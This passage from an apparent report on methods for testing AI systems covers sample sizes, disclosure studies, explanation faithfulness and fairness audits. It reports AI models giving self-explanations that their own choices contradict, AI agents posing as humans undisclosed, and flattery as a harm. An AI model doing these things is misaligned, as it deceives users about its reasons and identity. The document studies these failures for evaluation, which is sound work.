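Halving the gap that the study must detect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Adding a planted version doubles the total again, to about 4,360 people for a gap of five points at the 0.05 threshold, because it needs two language groups of its own. When participants only copy out prepared messages, software could send the messages instead at very little cost. The city needs participants to find out how residents really write and what they do with the advice.

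The 2026 guidelines recommend the 0.005 threshold for new claims that AI has caused something, because the field is young, researchers can analyse the same data in many ways, and early false alarms would set bad precedents. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for studies that publish their plan in advance and have more than 1,000 people per group, which the city's study would just satisfy. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

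A strict significance threshold is much better suited to testing a claim that there is an effect than a claim that there is none. With 1,090 people per group, moving from 0.05 to 0.005 would lower the chance of detecting the five-point gap from 80% to about 50%. A vendor that wants to report no gap could therefore improve its chance of passing by adopting the standard that sounds more rigorous.

Researchers who want to show compliance should instead report how large a gap is still consistent with their data. Even if exactly 80% of both groups got correct advice, a study with 1,090 people in each would have a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about 3.4 points in either direction. If the city decided beforehand to tolerate a gap of at most two points, this study would be too small to show that the gap is within that limit, even though it found no difference. Under the guidelines, researchers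 should also name a single main outcome before they start, so that a city can't measure ten things and announce only the one on which the chatbot did well.

### How many sessions it takes to see a rare event

Some violations are so harmful that a single case matters, such as the chatbot telling a tenant facing eviction to ignore a court letter. For these, the researchers may only need to check whether the violation ever happens, without comparing groups.

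If an event has probability *p* in each session, the probability of never seeing it in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 500 sessions without the event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. A chatbot that handles 100,000 sessions a year could still have up to 600 such cases.

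Researchers can use the same rule to plan the number of sessions. If an event occurs on average once every N sessions, they need about 3N sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| Rate of the event | Sessions for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,300 | 3,900 |
| 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 |

The section on autonomy explains where these two rates come from. Both sample sizes are adequate only if the researchers recognise the event when it happens and the sessions resemble ordinary use. It is doubtful that researchers will recognise the event if they rely on participants to report it. Eighteen thousand polite questions about simple tenancies would also give them little evidence of how an AI responds to a frightened tenant with a court letter.

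### The system people tested and the system people use

A study's result applies to the system participants used, which may not be the one residents get. The 2026 guidelines warn that a company can update a model mid-trial without telling the researchers, so early and late participants use different systems. They advise fixing the version for the length of the study. They also warn about testing a carefully configured system when the public will get the default settings. The city could cause a similar mismatch by rewriting the chatbot's instructions after the study, or by failing to update them when the benefit rules change.

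METR's two trials suggest how quickly a result can become outdated. For developers who took part in both, the estimated effect of AI went from a slowdown in early 2025 to a probable speed-up within about a year, although changes in who took part and which tasks they submitted explain some of the difference. By 2026, most programmers no longer used the tools tested in the first trial, so its estimate did not describe current AI.

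Even if researchers fix the chatbot's version, personalisation can make its answers in a study differ from those in real use. Many chatbots can store what a user has told them and draw on it later, but study participants usually start with empty accounts. A resident who has used the city's chatbot for six months may have told it about a debt or an illness, which may change how it answers her next question. If the city plans to switch on such a memory, the study needs some accounts with a realistic history. Researchers can write these histories in advance and assign them at random, which also lets them test whether a particular detail changes the advice.

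After the study ends, the city can keep the invented households, the prepared messages and the planted version, and have software rerun them whenever the model, the instructions or the benefit rules change. If the chatbot's answers get worse for one language group, the city should withdraw the update. If the answers stay the same, the city has evidence that the update did not introduce this bias for those households, but it still doesn't know how residents respond to the new version.

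## Testing transparency: disclosure, understanding and truthful explanation

A study that claims to test transparency could be testing for any of four failures. A company can hide from its customers that they are dealing with an AI. It can tell them but leave them unable to predict what the system will do. It can give them clear but false explanations, or publish documentation with gaps and errors. Each failure needs its own violation statement and test.

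| Violation statement | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The company does not tell people that they are dealing with AI | Ask people who or what they dealt with, and compare their answers with the truth | Participants often miss it, but it is visible in the study's data if the researchers know the truth |
| People who read the system's explanations predict its output no better than people who don't | Have both groups predict the output for new cases | Visible only in the study's data |
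| The explanation cites factors that did not produce the output, or omits one that did | Change a factor and see whether the output changes | Visible only in the study's data if the factor ever changes an output, otherwise hidden |
| The documentation lacks something users need to know, or gets it wrong | Have users look for answers in it, then check those answers | Participants can notice gaps, but many errors are hidden |

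### Whether people know that it is AI

Anyone can check whether a chat window has a notice that the user is talking to an AI, but researchers need participants to find out whether people take the notice in and what they believe when there is none. Recent experiments suggest that people often don't recognise AI easily, so a missing notice could do harm.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people for five-minute text conversations. An interrogator wrote to a human and an AI at the same time and then decided which was the human. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers instructed it to pose as an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, served as a planted violation, and interrogators took it for the human only 23% of the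 time.

These interrogators knew that one of the two was an AI, something customers usually don't know. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents among 786 people who worked on tasks in groups of three. Afterwards, participants labelled each teammate as human or AI, or said they were not sure. They labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human teammates, and a gap that small could be chance. A disclosure study therefore needs some participants who deal with a human, because otherwise researchers can't tell recognition from guessing.

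Using features of the conversation such as word choice and tone, a statistical model identified the AI in 95% of the groups with two humans and one AI, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. Participants had relied on signs such as speed and fluency, which had little to do with who was human. The researchers did not need the model to measure these mistakes, because they had put the AI agents into the groups themselves and could count how often participants were wrong. Researchers who know which members are AI can detect concealment even when it fools every participant.

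Outsiders may not have this knowledge. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes how a University of Zurich team posted AI-generated comments from dozens of accounts on a Reddit debating forum between November 2024 and March 2025. The forum's moderators learned of it only afterwards. A survey of the forum's users that winter would probably have recorded an ordinary debate. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A disclosure study also has to withhold the truth temporarily, but Yan and colleagues studied people who had agreed to take part in research, and told them about the AI at the end.

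Other studies mostly agree that people are poor at this. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that covered text, images and voices. In 17, the researchers doubted that people did better than chance, and in six they concluded that people did. One study of 21 women found 85% accuracy among those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI, and 52% among the rest. The sample is tiny, but the gap suggests that results from people who are looking for an AI may not apply to people who aren't.

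Some people do much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), non-experts were close to chance at recognising AI-written articles, while five frequent users were highly accurate. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that Czech speakers improved when they got immediate feedback. The 17 participants in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reached 72% accuracy in group discussions, perhaps because the AI agents wrote messages more than three times as long as the humans'. But Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and experience with chatbots, and Yan and colleagues found none between accuracy and knowledge of AI, so a company can't excuse a missing notice by saying its customers are used to AI.

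The timing of the question also matters. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), researchers told people after a video call that their partner had been an AI, then asked how long it had taken them to realise. Some answered less than ten seconds. They may have been right, but people who have been told the answer can easily misremember having suspected it. Asking a neutral question first, as Yan and colleagues did, is safer.

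People can also be unaware of an AI that they never talk to. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* cites a 2015 study in which 62% of Facebook users did not know that the company's software chose which posts they saw. Many were surprised and angry when they found out, but their later satisfaction with Facebook was no different. A satisfaction survey would therefore not have shown that users were unaware of the software. The section on current laws covers whether the law requires a notice.

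### Understanding as prediction

The quickest way to test understanding is to ask people whether they understand, but their answers only show whether they feel informed. For example, one measure collected by Rismani and colleagues has participants rate their agreement with "I understand the process by which the decision was made". To establish that participants understand the process, a study has to have them demonstrate it.

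Researchers usually test understanding by having participants predict what the system will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) uses two versions of this test. In forward simulation, participants get a case and an explanation and predict the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, they get a case, the output and an explanation, and predict the output for a slightly different case.

The correct prediction is whatever the system does, even when the system is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) applies this rule to a model that identifies birds. A participant who names the right bird gets no credit if the model names another one. Otherwise a good birdwatcher could score well without learning anything about the model. The rule doesn't help much if the model is nearly always right, so the test should include plenty of the model's mistakes. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022),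 a survey of user studies, describes a task that scores people only on cases the model gets wrong.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, compared predictions with ratings. Their 200 participants predicted whether an AI would label each of a series of jagged curves A or B. The researchers had simulated the AI, so they knew its rule. One stretch of each curve decided the label, which was A if the stretch contained a peak and B if it contained a valley. The explanation was a coloured highlight. For one group, it covered exactly that stretch. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch. Everyone had 20 practice rounds with feedback and then made 20 predictions without it.

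People with the correct highlight predicted 69% of the labels. The groups whose highlights had 70% and 55% overlap with the correct one predicted 54% and 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Yet 40% and 37% of these two groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with the correct highlight. Ratings were related to accuracy only when the highlight was fully correct, and then only weakly, so they were least informative when the explanation was bad, which is when a tester most needs them.

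Prediction is also an incomplete measure of understanding. In the group with the correct highlight, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, but only 12 of them could describe the rule, and nine of them described a wrong one. Many others in that group stayed near chance, so people can fail to understand even a correct explanation. Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves so that nobody could rely on background knowledge. People may do better with a loan or a diagnosis, where they have some idea of what should matter.

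*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar gap with a language model. Its 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, though a two-point gain could easily be due to chance in a study this small. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

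The test needs a comparison without explanations. People predicted 61.4% of the answers without them, so a vendor who reported only that people with explanations predicted 63% would be crediting the explanations with predictions people could make anyway.

Researchers sometimes save money by having language models make the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict correctly without using the explanation, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean the explanation helped. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model made the same prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time, so it would have been a poor substitute for them.

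### Checking an explanation by changing the input

An explanation can help people predict a system's decisions and still be false. Suppose a lender's software decides by postcode, but the explanation it shows applicants gives their income as the deciding factor. If richer and poorer people live in different postcodes, anyone who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes two qualities of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Baer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations increased people's trust even when they were wrong, and others in which nonsensical explanations reduced it. People can evidently reject some bad explanations, but their trust is poor evidence that an explanation is true.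 Researchers can test how poor by giving one group real reasons and another an empty explanation, such as "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria". If both groups trust the lender equally, trust does not show that an explanation contains information, let alone that it is true.

Language models make this problem worse because they write fluent explanations for almost anything. Testers can check such an explanation in four steps:

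1. Give the model a case and record its answer and explanation.
2. Work out what the explanation implies for a slightly different case.
3. Give the model that second case in a new session.
4. Compare its answer with what the explanation implied.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked GPT-5.2 whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to go straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. This principle does not depend on gender, so the model should also go straight on if the men and women trade places. When the researchers swapped them, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

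A single reversal like this is suggestive, but it could have other causes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models can give different answers to identical inputs, and that even removing a comma can change an answer. It also warns that artificial edits can make a text so unnatural that the model reacts to the oddness. These are good objections to careless tests, and testers can deal with most of them by running each version many times, adding a version with a trivial change, and using realistic cases.

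Suppose the model swerves in 5 of 100 runs of the original dilemma, in 8 of 100 after a trivial rewording, and in 70 of 100 after the people's genders are swapped. Random variation and sensitivity to wording can't plausibly account for the last figure. Gender affected the choice, but the model's explanation didn't mention it.

It is harder to show that a factor cited in the explanation played no part in the decision. If a lender refuses an applicant because of low income and high debt, and either alone would have been enough, raising her income won't change the decision, even though income was a real reason. Testers need cases where the cited factor should decide the outcome.

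As with any principle, finding no violation does not prove compliance. Testers need access to the model's internals to find a factor that never changes an output. The section on choosing other evidence discusses this access.

Mayne and colleagues also ran a large-scale version of the test on 18 models, with 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The researchers calculated

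gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

where *A*₁ is the share of correct predictions with the explanation and *A*₀ the share without it. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. The results led to the same conclusion when the researchers used the reasoning that models write out before answering instead of the explanations they give to users. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain some real information about how it decides.

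But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Some of these may have been hard cases. In the income-prediction task, these failures were no more common when the second case differed in sex, race or age, so most of them probably did not come from hidden social bias. Still, someone who was refused a loan can't tell from a good average whether her own explanation is misleading.

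These were leading models in late 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the task. A vendor therefore can't rely on published results for a different model, or even for the same model on a different task.

Participant ratings can't replace this test. Two models could give the same answer to the car dilemma and explain it in the same words, even though one follows the principle it cites and the other protects women. Participants who see only the dilemma, the answer and the explanation would see the same material from both models, so their ratings can't tell the models apart. Participants could find the difference by trying the swapped dilemma themselves, but the evidence would then be the two outputs, which software can collect without participants.

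### Explanations that help without being true

Someone might reply that an explanation doesn't need to describe accurately how the system reached its answer, as long as it helps. People explain their own decisions imperfectly too, and a doctor may find a clear argument for a diagnosis more useful than an accurate account of billions of calculations.

Herrewijnen and colleagues develop a careful version of this view. They argue that researchers should judge explanations partly by whether they help people make better-informed decisions, and that it can be useful to treat a language model's explanation as an argument for someone to evaluate. If a model cites a shadow on a scan to support a diagnosis, a doctor can look for the shadow. Whether the shadow led the model to the diagnosis matters less, because she is judging the diagnosis and can check the scan. To test whether such arguments help,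 researchers can run a randomized trial that compares doctors' diagnoses with and without them.

This works because the doctor has independent evidence, which the loan applicant lacks. If the lender tells her that her income was too low when the real reason was her postcode, she may spend a year earning more and be refused again. She may also fail to challenge a decision she had good grounds to contest. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this limit, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and they want usefulness to complement faithfulness, not replace it.

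The right test depends on what the company claims. If it offers "points to consider", the right test is a study of whether they improve users' decisions. If it offers "the reasons for our decision", it is making a claim about how the system works. That claim has to be checked against the system, because a false explanation can still satisfy users or even serve them well. A company that makes both claims needs both tests.

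### Missing and mistaken documentation

Explanations of single decisions leave out much of what people need to know about a system. *Transparency and Accountability* describes a study of what radiologists wanted to know before trusting an AI that analyses medical images. The radiologists asked how it compared with human experts, what data its makers had trained it on, where it was too sensitive and whether it had information they didn't.

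Such questions make a good test of documentation. Researchers can give radiologists the manual and a list of questions, then record which ones they answer, how long they take and whether they interpret the manual correctly. If nobody can find out what the system is bad at, the manual is inadequate, whether the information is missing or just hard to find. The questions should come from people who do the job, since the people who wrote the manual would probably ask questions it already answers.

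But a radiologist who finds an answer in the manual usually can't tell whether it is correct. Some statements are easy to check by using the system. If the manual describes a button that shows earlier scans and the button is missing, participants will notice. Researchers can check a stated error rate without participants by running the system on scans with confirmed diagnoses.

Statements about how the makers built the system are much harder to check from outside. Suppose the manual says the training data included patients of all ages, and the system is less accurate for people over 80. This is a reason for suspicion, but the makers may have included plenty of older patients and still built a model that does badly on them. An auditor has to see the training records to find out whether the statement is true.

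## Testing fairness: what one user sees and what a comparison shows

Whether a system treated a user fairly depends partly on how it treated other people, whose results she usually can't see. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm mainly showed advertisements for "typically female professions" to women in the Netherlands. A woman who saw an advertisement for a receptionist would have had no reason to complain, because she couldn't see which jobs men were being shown. Software also rarely gives people the kind of clue that a prejudiced manager may give in a remark.

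### Four kinds of unfairness

Suppose a company uses software to screen job applicants, who record spoken answers to a few questions. The software could be unfair in at least four ways.

| Violation | Example | What researchers need to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes | The software invites a smaller share of women than of men to an interview | The decisions for both groups |
| Unequal error rates | It rejects qualified women more often than qualified men | The decisions, and ground truth about who was qualified |
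| Unequal quality of service | It transcribes answers less accurately for people with some accents | Recordings of the same answers by speakers with each accent |
| Different treatment of otherwise identical people | It rejects an application under a woman's name and accepts the same one under a man's | Applications that differ only in the name |

An applicant might notice a bad transcript of her own answers, but she wouldn't know that other people got better ones. The other three violations are visible only in the study's data.

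Researchers can't simply demand that a system avoid all four, because the first two requirements can conflict. Let *b* be the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, *T* the share of qualified applicants whom the software invites, and *F* the share of unqualified applicants whom it invites. The share of the whole group that gets an invitation is then

*bT* + (1 − *b*)*F*

Equal error rates mean that *T* and *F* are the same for men and women. If *b* differs between the two groups, the software can invite equal shares of both only if *T* = *F*, meaning it invites unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones. For example, if 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women hold a licence the job requires, software that makes no mistakes invites twice as many men as women.

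Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem, which they call infra-marginality, in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*. Some differences in outcomes may still be unfair. In their main example, a set of records about American defendants, a larger share of Black than of white defendants were later rearrested. Some of that difference may come from how the police choose whom to arrest, so an auditor who treats the records as ground truth could build that bias into the test.

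### Bias that people see and overlook

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) tested whether giving users more information helps them recognise unfairness. They ran three online experiments with 769 participants and 12 versions of a prototype that classified facial expressions. They showed participants examples of the faces from which the AI had supposedly learned to recognise emotions, and asked them whether the system treated every racial group equally.

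Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments that varied the race of the happy and sad faces shown to participants. In the first, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. The second tested a lack of representation, for example by showing only white faces for both emotions. The third had five conditions: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, all white faces, all Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. Most participants in the first two experiments were white, while the third had equal numbers of Black and white participants.

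Across the three experiments, most people noticed no bias. Participants generally noticed it only when the AI performed worse for one group, for example by classifying white people's expressions correctly and Black people's wrongly. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to identify the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. The 12 versions had an average of about 64 participants each, so comparisons by race within a version probably involve small groups.

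Some participants may have had a sensible reason for their answer, since skewed training data makes biased results likely but doesn't prove them, and the question was about how the system treated people. Even so, a company can't assume that publishing its training data will let users spot a problem. A description of the data can also reassure people without good reason. In *Communicating and Combating Algorithmic Bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 participants, those who saw signs of racial diversity among the training images or the people who labelled them expected the system to be fairer and trusted it more. A vendor could publish such a description without making the product any more accurate.

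The effect of biased performance is more encouraging, because it suggests that people can recognise unequal treatment when they see results for both groups, but ordinary users see only their own. People also overlook some kinds of bias more than others. *People readily spot gender and race bias but often overlook discrimination* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports research in which people judged outcomes biased by attractiveness much less harshly than those biased by gender or race, largely because they often failed to notice the attractiveness bias. A panel of users might therefore catch a system that favours men but miss one that favours good-looking people.

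### Giving users something to compare

Users are more useful testers when they can make the comparison themselves. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website where people enter two prompts for Stable Diffusion, an AI that makes images from text, and see the results side by side. Forty-five students at an American university looked for harmful output and wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared the output of different prompts.

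One participant asked for pictures of "Pakistani people" and at first saw nothing wrong with them. The participant noticed that the Pakistani images were much worse in quality only after asking for "Indian people". Others recognised a problem when they looked back through their earlier prompts.

The 74% figure doesn't show how often people would make comparisons without encouragement. The website was designed for comparing prompts, and participants spent 83% of their time on the comparison page. Deng and colleagues also had no control group that used an ordinary image generator, so they can't say how many more problems the website helped people find.

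A report of this kind is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence of bias. Image generators give different results each time, so someone who tries enough pairs of prompts will eventually find one whose results look biased just by chance. To test the Pakistani case, researchers could generate several hundred images from each prompt and have people rate their quality without knowing which prompt produced them.

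The reports also reflected what participants thought to look for. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags that participants used to name the affected groups, and no report combined income with age, or education with disability. Deng and colleagues had other people review whether the reports made sense. In a few cases the researchers understood the harm but most of the reviewers did not, possibly because it affected a minority that few of them belonged to. A company that acts only on reports that most reviewers endorse could therefore discard important reports of harm to minorities.

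### Paired testing

Paired testing makes the same comparison systematically, as in the study of fluent and broken English. Researchers submit many pairs of cases that are identical except for one signal, such as a name that suggests a woman or a man, and compare the results.

It is harder to do this with a system that adapts to its users, since people who differ in age or gender usually also behave differently. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, express the comparison they want as

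Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π]

*Y* measures what the platform shows, such as the share of toxic posts, and E means its average. The signals *s*₁ and *s*₀ could be displayed ages of 55 and 25. The user's way of behaving, π, has to be the same in both terms. With human volunteers, π would usually change along with the signal, so the researchers used AI agents, which makes their work an audit and not a user study.

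Researchers ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days, starting at the American election in November 2024. They used GPT-4o to choose what each account liked and followed, based on one of 14 personas with a fixed age, gender, background and political outlook. Each persona had 80 accounts with the same instructions. Of these, 20 displayed the persona's own details, 20 a different location, 20 a different age and 20 a different gender. The researchers then measured how much more of six kinds of content, including toxic and political posts, appeared in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one.

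On average, the displayed details made little difference. Two of the 18 average effects were significant at the 5% level, but neither was after correcting for the number of tests. But an average can hide opposite effects. If appearing older raises toxic content by five points for one persona and lowers it by five for another, the average effect is zero.

The researchers estimated the effect of each of the three signals on each of the six kinds of content for each of the 14 personas, which gives 252 coefficients. Of these, 26 were statistically significant at the 5% level. If the signals had no effect, about 12.6 (5% of 252) would be expected to be significant by chance. The count doesn't show which of the 26 effects are real, and it isn't a clean test of whether any are, because the coefficients are not independent.

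A joint test deals with this better. For each kind of content, it checks whether all 42 coefficients together are further from zero than chance would explain, including those too small to pass individually. They were for all six kinds, even after correction. This is decent evidence that X responded to the displayed details for some personas, but it doesn't show which ones. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the audit exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts. All the accounts were also new, and X may rely more on profile details when it has little other information about a user.

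The audit also shows why the personas being compared need to behave the same way. X's algorithmic feed had 80% more toxic content than the chronological feed for left-leaning personas, but no clear increase for right-leaning ones. The two groups liked and followed different things, so the gap does not show that X treated otherwise identical people differently.

Paired tests have two important weaknesses. First, the system may not pick up the signal. X doesn't ask for a user's gender, so the researchers conveyed it through the display name, and they could not check whether X inferred anything from it. The lack of an average gender effect might only mean that X didn't infer gender from the name. Second, a paired test keeps constant the things through which a bias may work. If the hiring software penalises gaps in employment, it will reject women more often, because women more often take time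 off to raise children. But changing the name on an application leaves the gap in place, so the software would pass the paired test. Researchers would have to compare real groups of men and women to find the difference.

### Sampling by group

User studies work well for finding unequal quality of service. To test the hiring software's transcripts, researchers could recruit people with several accents, have them all read the same answers aloud, and count the errors. Software that imitates accents can't easily replace these people, because it may not make the sounds that cause the errors.

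The researchers have to recruit by group instead of taking whoever volunteers. Detecting a gap between success rates of 80% and 75% takes about 1,090 people per group, by the sample-size calculation given earlier. If 2% of the population has a particular accent, a random sample would need about 54,500 people to include 1,090 with that accent. A study of 1,000 random applicants would include about 20, and its average success rate could look excellent even if the system failed half of those 20.

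Combinations of characteristics such as sex and age, called intersections, make the problem worse. In this invented example, the four groups are the same size, and each figure is the share of answers that the software transcribes correctly.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Men | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both sexes | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The software looks fair when users are compared by sex or age alone, yet it serves older women and younger men much worse than everyone else. Two sexes, four age bands and six ethnic groups already make 48 combinations, and testing each with 1,090 participants would take more than 52,000 people. Cha (2026) notes in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that testing every combination can be intractable. Researchers have to choose the combinations where they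 have most reason to expect a problem, and reports from users can help them choose.

Cha also argues that members of the same group can disagree about what harms them. She cites a study in which GPT more often recommended the film *Black Panther* to people with names common among Black Americans. One of these users may like the recommendation, while another may feel stereotyped. A paired test can show that the recommendations differ, but researchers have to ask people whether the difference harms them.

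Some decisions affect people before they become users. If a platform never shows a job advertisement to older people, they will not apply, and a study of applicants could find that the hiring software treats all applicants equally. Researchers could have men and women of all ages record the advertisements they see, but the records would not show whether the advertiser, the algorithm or people's own earlier clicks caused a difference.

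Outside tests can help. In the Dutch case, research by the campaign group Global Witness established the presumption of discrimination, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. A French watchdog reached a similar conclusion about Facebook's job advertisements in October 2025, but Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected it, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). An auditor would need the platform's records to determine the cause. Recruiters make other decisions after the software has finished, and they may follow its biased recommendations. The section on responsibility covers this problem.

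### Fairness ratings and favourable results

Many studies ask people how fair a system is, but the answers depend heavily on whether the person got what she wanted. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed this with 579 people who did small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They told participants that an algorithm would decide whether they earned a qualification for better-paid work, but assigned a pass or fail at random. Some participants saw a table showing error rates of 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, with large gaps by race and age. Others saw nearly equal error rates.

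Failing lowered the fairness rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while seeing the biased table lowered it by only 0.40. By these estimates, people who passed under the biased algorithm rated it about 0.6 points fairer than people who failed rated the unbiased one. These participants saw the comparison and had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could continue, so inattention is unlikely to explain the smaller effect of bias.

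In the first study in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024), 368 participants each applied for simulated loans up to ten times. For some participants, the AI approved "red" applicants 20 percentage points more often than "blue" applicants with the same credit score. After each application, participants saw the approval rates for both groups.

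| Who rated the AI | Average fairness rating (maximum 30) |
|---|---|
| Everyone with the fair AI | 18.77 |
| Everyone with the unfair AI | 18.02 |
| Red applicants with the unfair AI | 19.0 |
| Blue applicants with the unfair AI | 17.0 |

The difference in average ratings between the fair and unfair AI could easily be due to chance. Blue applicants did rate the unfair AI lower, but they also got fewer loans, so their ratings may reflect disappointment as much as recognition of the bias. Behaviour didn't reveal the bias either, since people applied about as often whether the AI was fair or not. In one arm of a second study, where applicants with low credit scores found it hardest to improve their scores, average ratings were reliably lower for the unfair AI. Ratings can therefore sometimes detect a large bias, but a tester can't know in advance whether they will.

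The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied 329 German students whose lecturers used the same rule to assign all course topics. Some students believed that an AI had decided, and others that the lecturer had. Neither this belief nor an assurance that the process was fair affected the fairness ratings, which closely followed how favourable students found their own topic. However, students judged favourability themselves, so those who thought the process fair may have rated their topic more favourably as a result. An online experiment with 929 people, which Pfeuffer from the same team also worked on, avoided this problem by varying the outcome itself. The outcome was again the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness.

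People's ideas of fairness can also differ from an auditor's. Tong and colleagues asked 85 people, recruited largely through computer science and data science networks, to rate AI systems that detect cancer in patients of two races. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no information about differences between the races, or when separately trained models did equally well for both. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to consider it fairer to keep the difference. In one question, that meant accepting 78% accuracy for one race and 88% for the other, although another option offered 88% for both. Participants may have thought that option unrealistic, and patients of the first race might have answered differently.

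### When the experience is part of fairness

There is a good case that users' ratings sometimes measure fairness itself, although this section has so far treated them as poor measurements of something else. Esch and colleagues describe four kinds of justice that researchers distinguish in organisations. Distributive justice concerns the result, procedural justice how the decision was made, informational justice whether people got adequate explanations, and interpersonal justice whether they were treated with respect. A lender that ignores an applicant's evidence and insults her has wronged her even if it was right to refuse the loan. An audit of approval rates would miss this, and the applicant is probably the best source of evidence about it.

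Earlier research found that people who consider a procedure fair are often more willing to accept a bad result. Gemalmaz and Yin summarise an experiment on loan decisions in which explanations and a chance to contest the decision affected perceived fairness, while human oversight had little effect. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that the experiment had 267 participants. If a company gives people no way to object, equal error rates don't justify dismissing their complaints.

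But here too, the result people get influences how they rate the procedure. In the study of course topics, students who liked their topic gave higher ratings on all four kinds of justice, including respect. To learn how people experienced a procedure, researchers should therefore compare people who got the same result, such as applicants refused a loan under the old procedure and applicants refused one under the new procedure. They should also ask specific questions, such as "Could you correct a mistake in your application?", because answers to a general question about fairness are more likely to reflect the loan decision.

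Applicants can report only the part of a lender's procedure that they saw. If a lender offers an appeal form but nobody reads the appeals, refused applicants may still feel heard. Researchers can test whether anyone reads the appeals by submitting applications with an error planted in the lender's records, appealing the refusals, and counting how many the lender corrects.

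## Testing for harm and benefit

A system can treat everyone equally and still leave them all worse off. Non-maleficence requires that a system not harm people, and beneficence requires that it do them some good. One trial can test both if it randomly assigns some people to the system and others to whatever they would otherwise have used.

Whether a study can find a harm depends mostly on how soon it happens, how common it is and whom it affects. Some harms are pleasant, so the people affected don't complain.

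| Kind of harm | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate and common | A patient stays at home when she should go to hospital | Visible only in the study's data, if the researchers know the right answer |
| Immediate and rare | One conversation in 10,000 ends in an injury | Visible in principle, but nearly every study is too small |
| Delayed | A user comes to depend on a chatbot and sees friends less | Visible only in the study's data, if the study lasts long enough |
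| Welcome to the user | Flattery convinces someone that she was right in a quarrel | Visible only in the study's data, and users' ratings point the wrong way |
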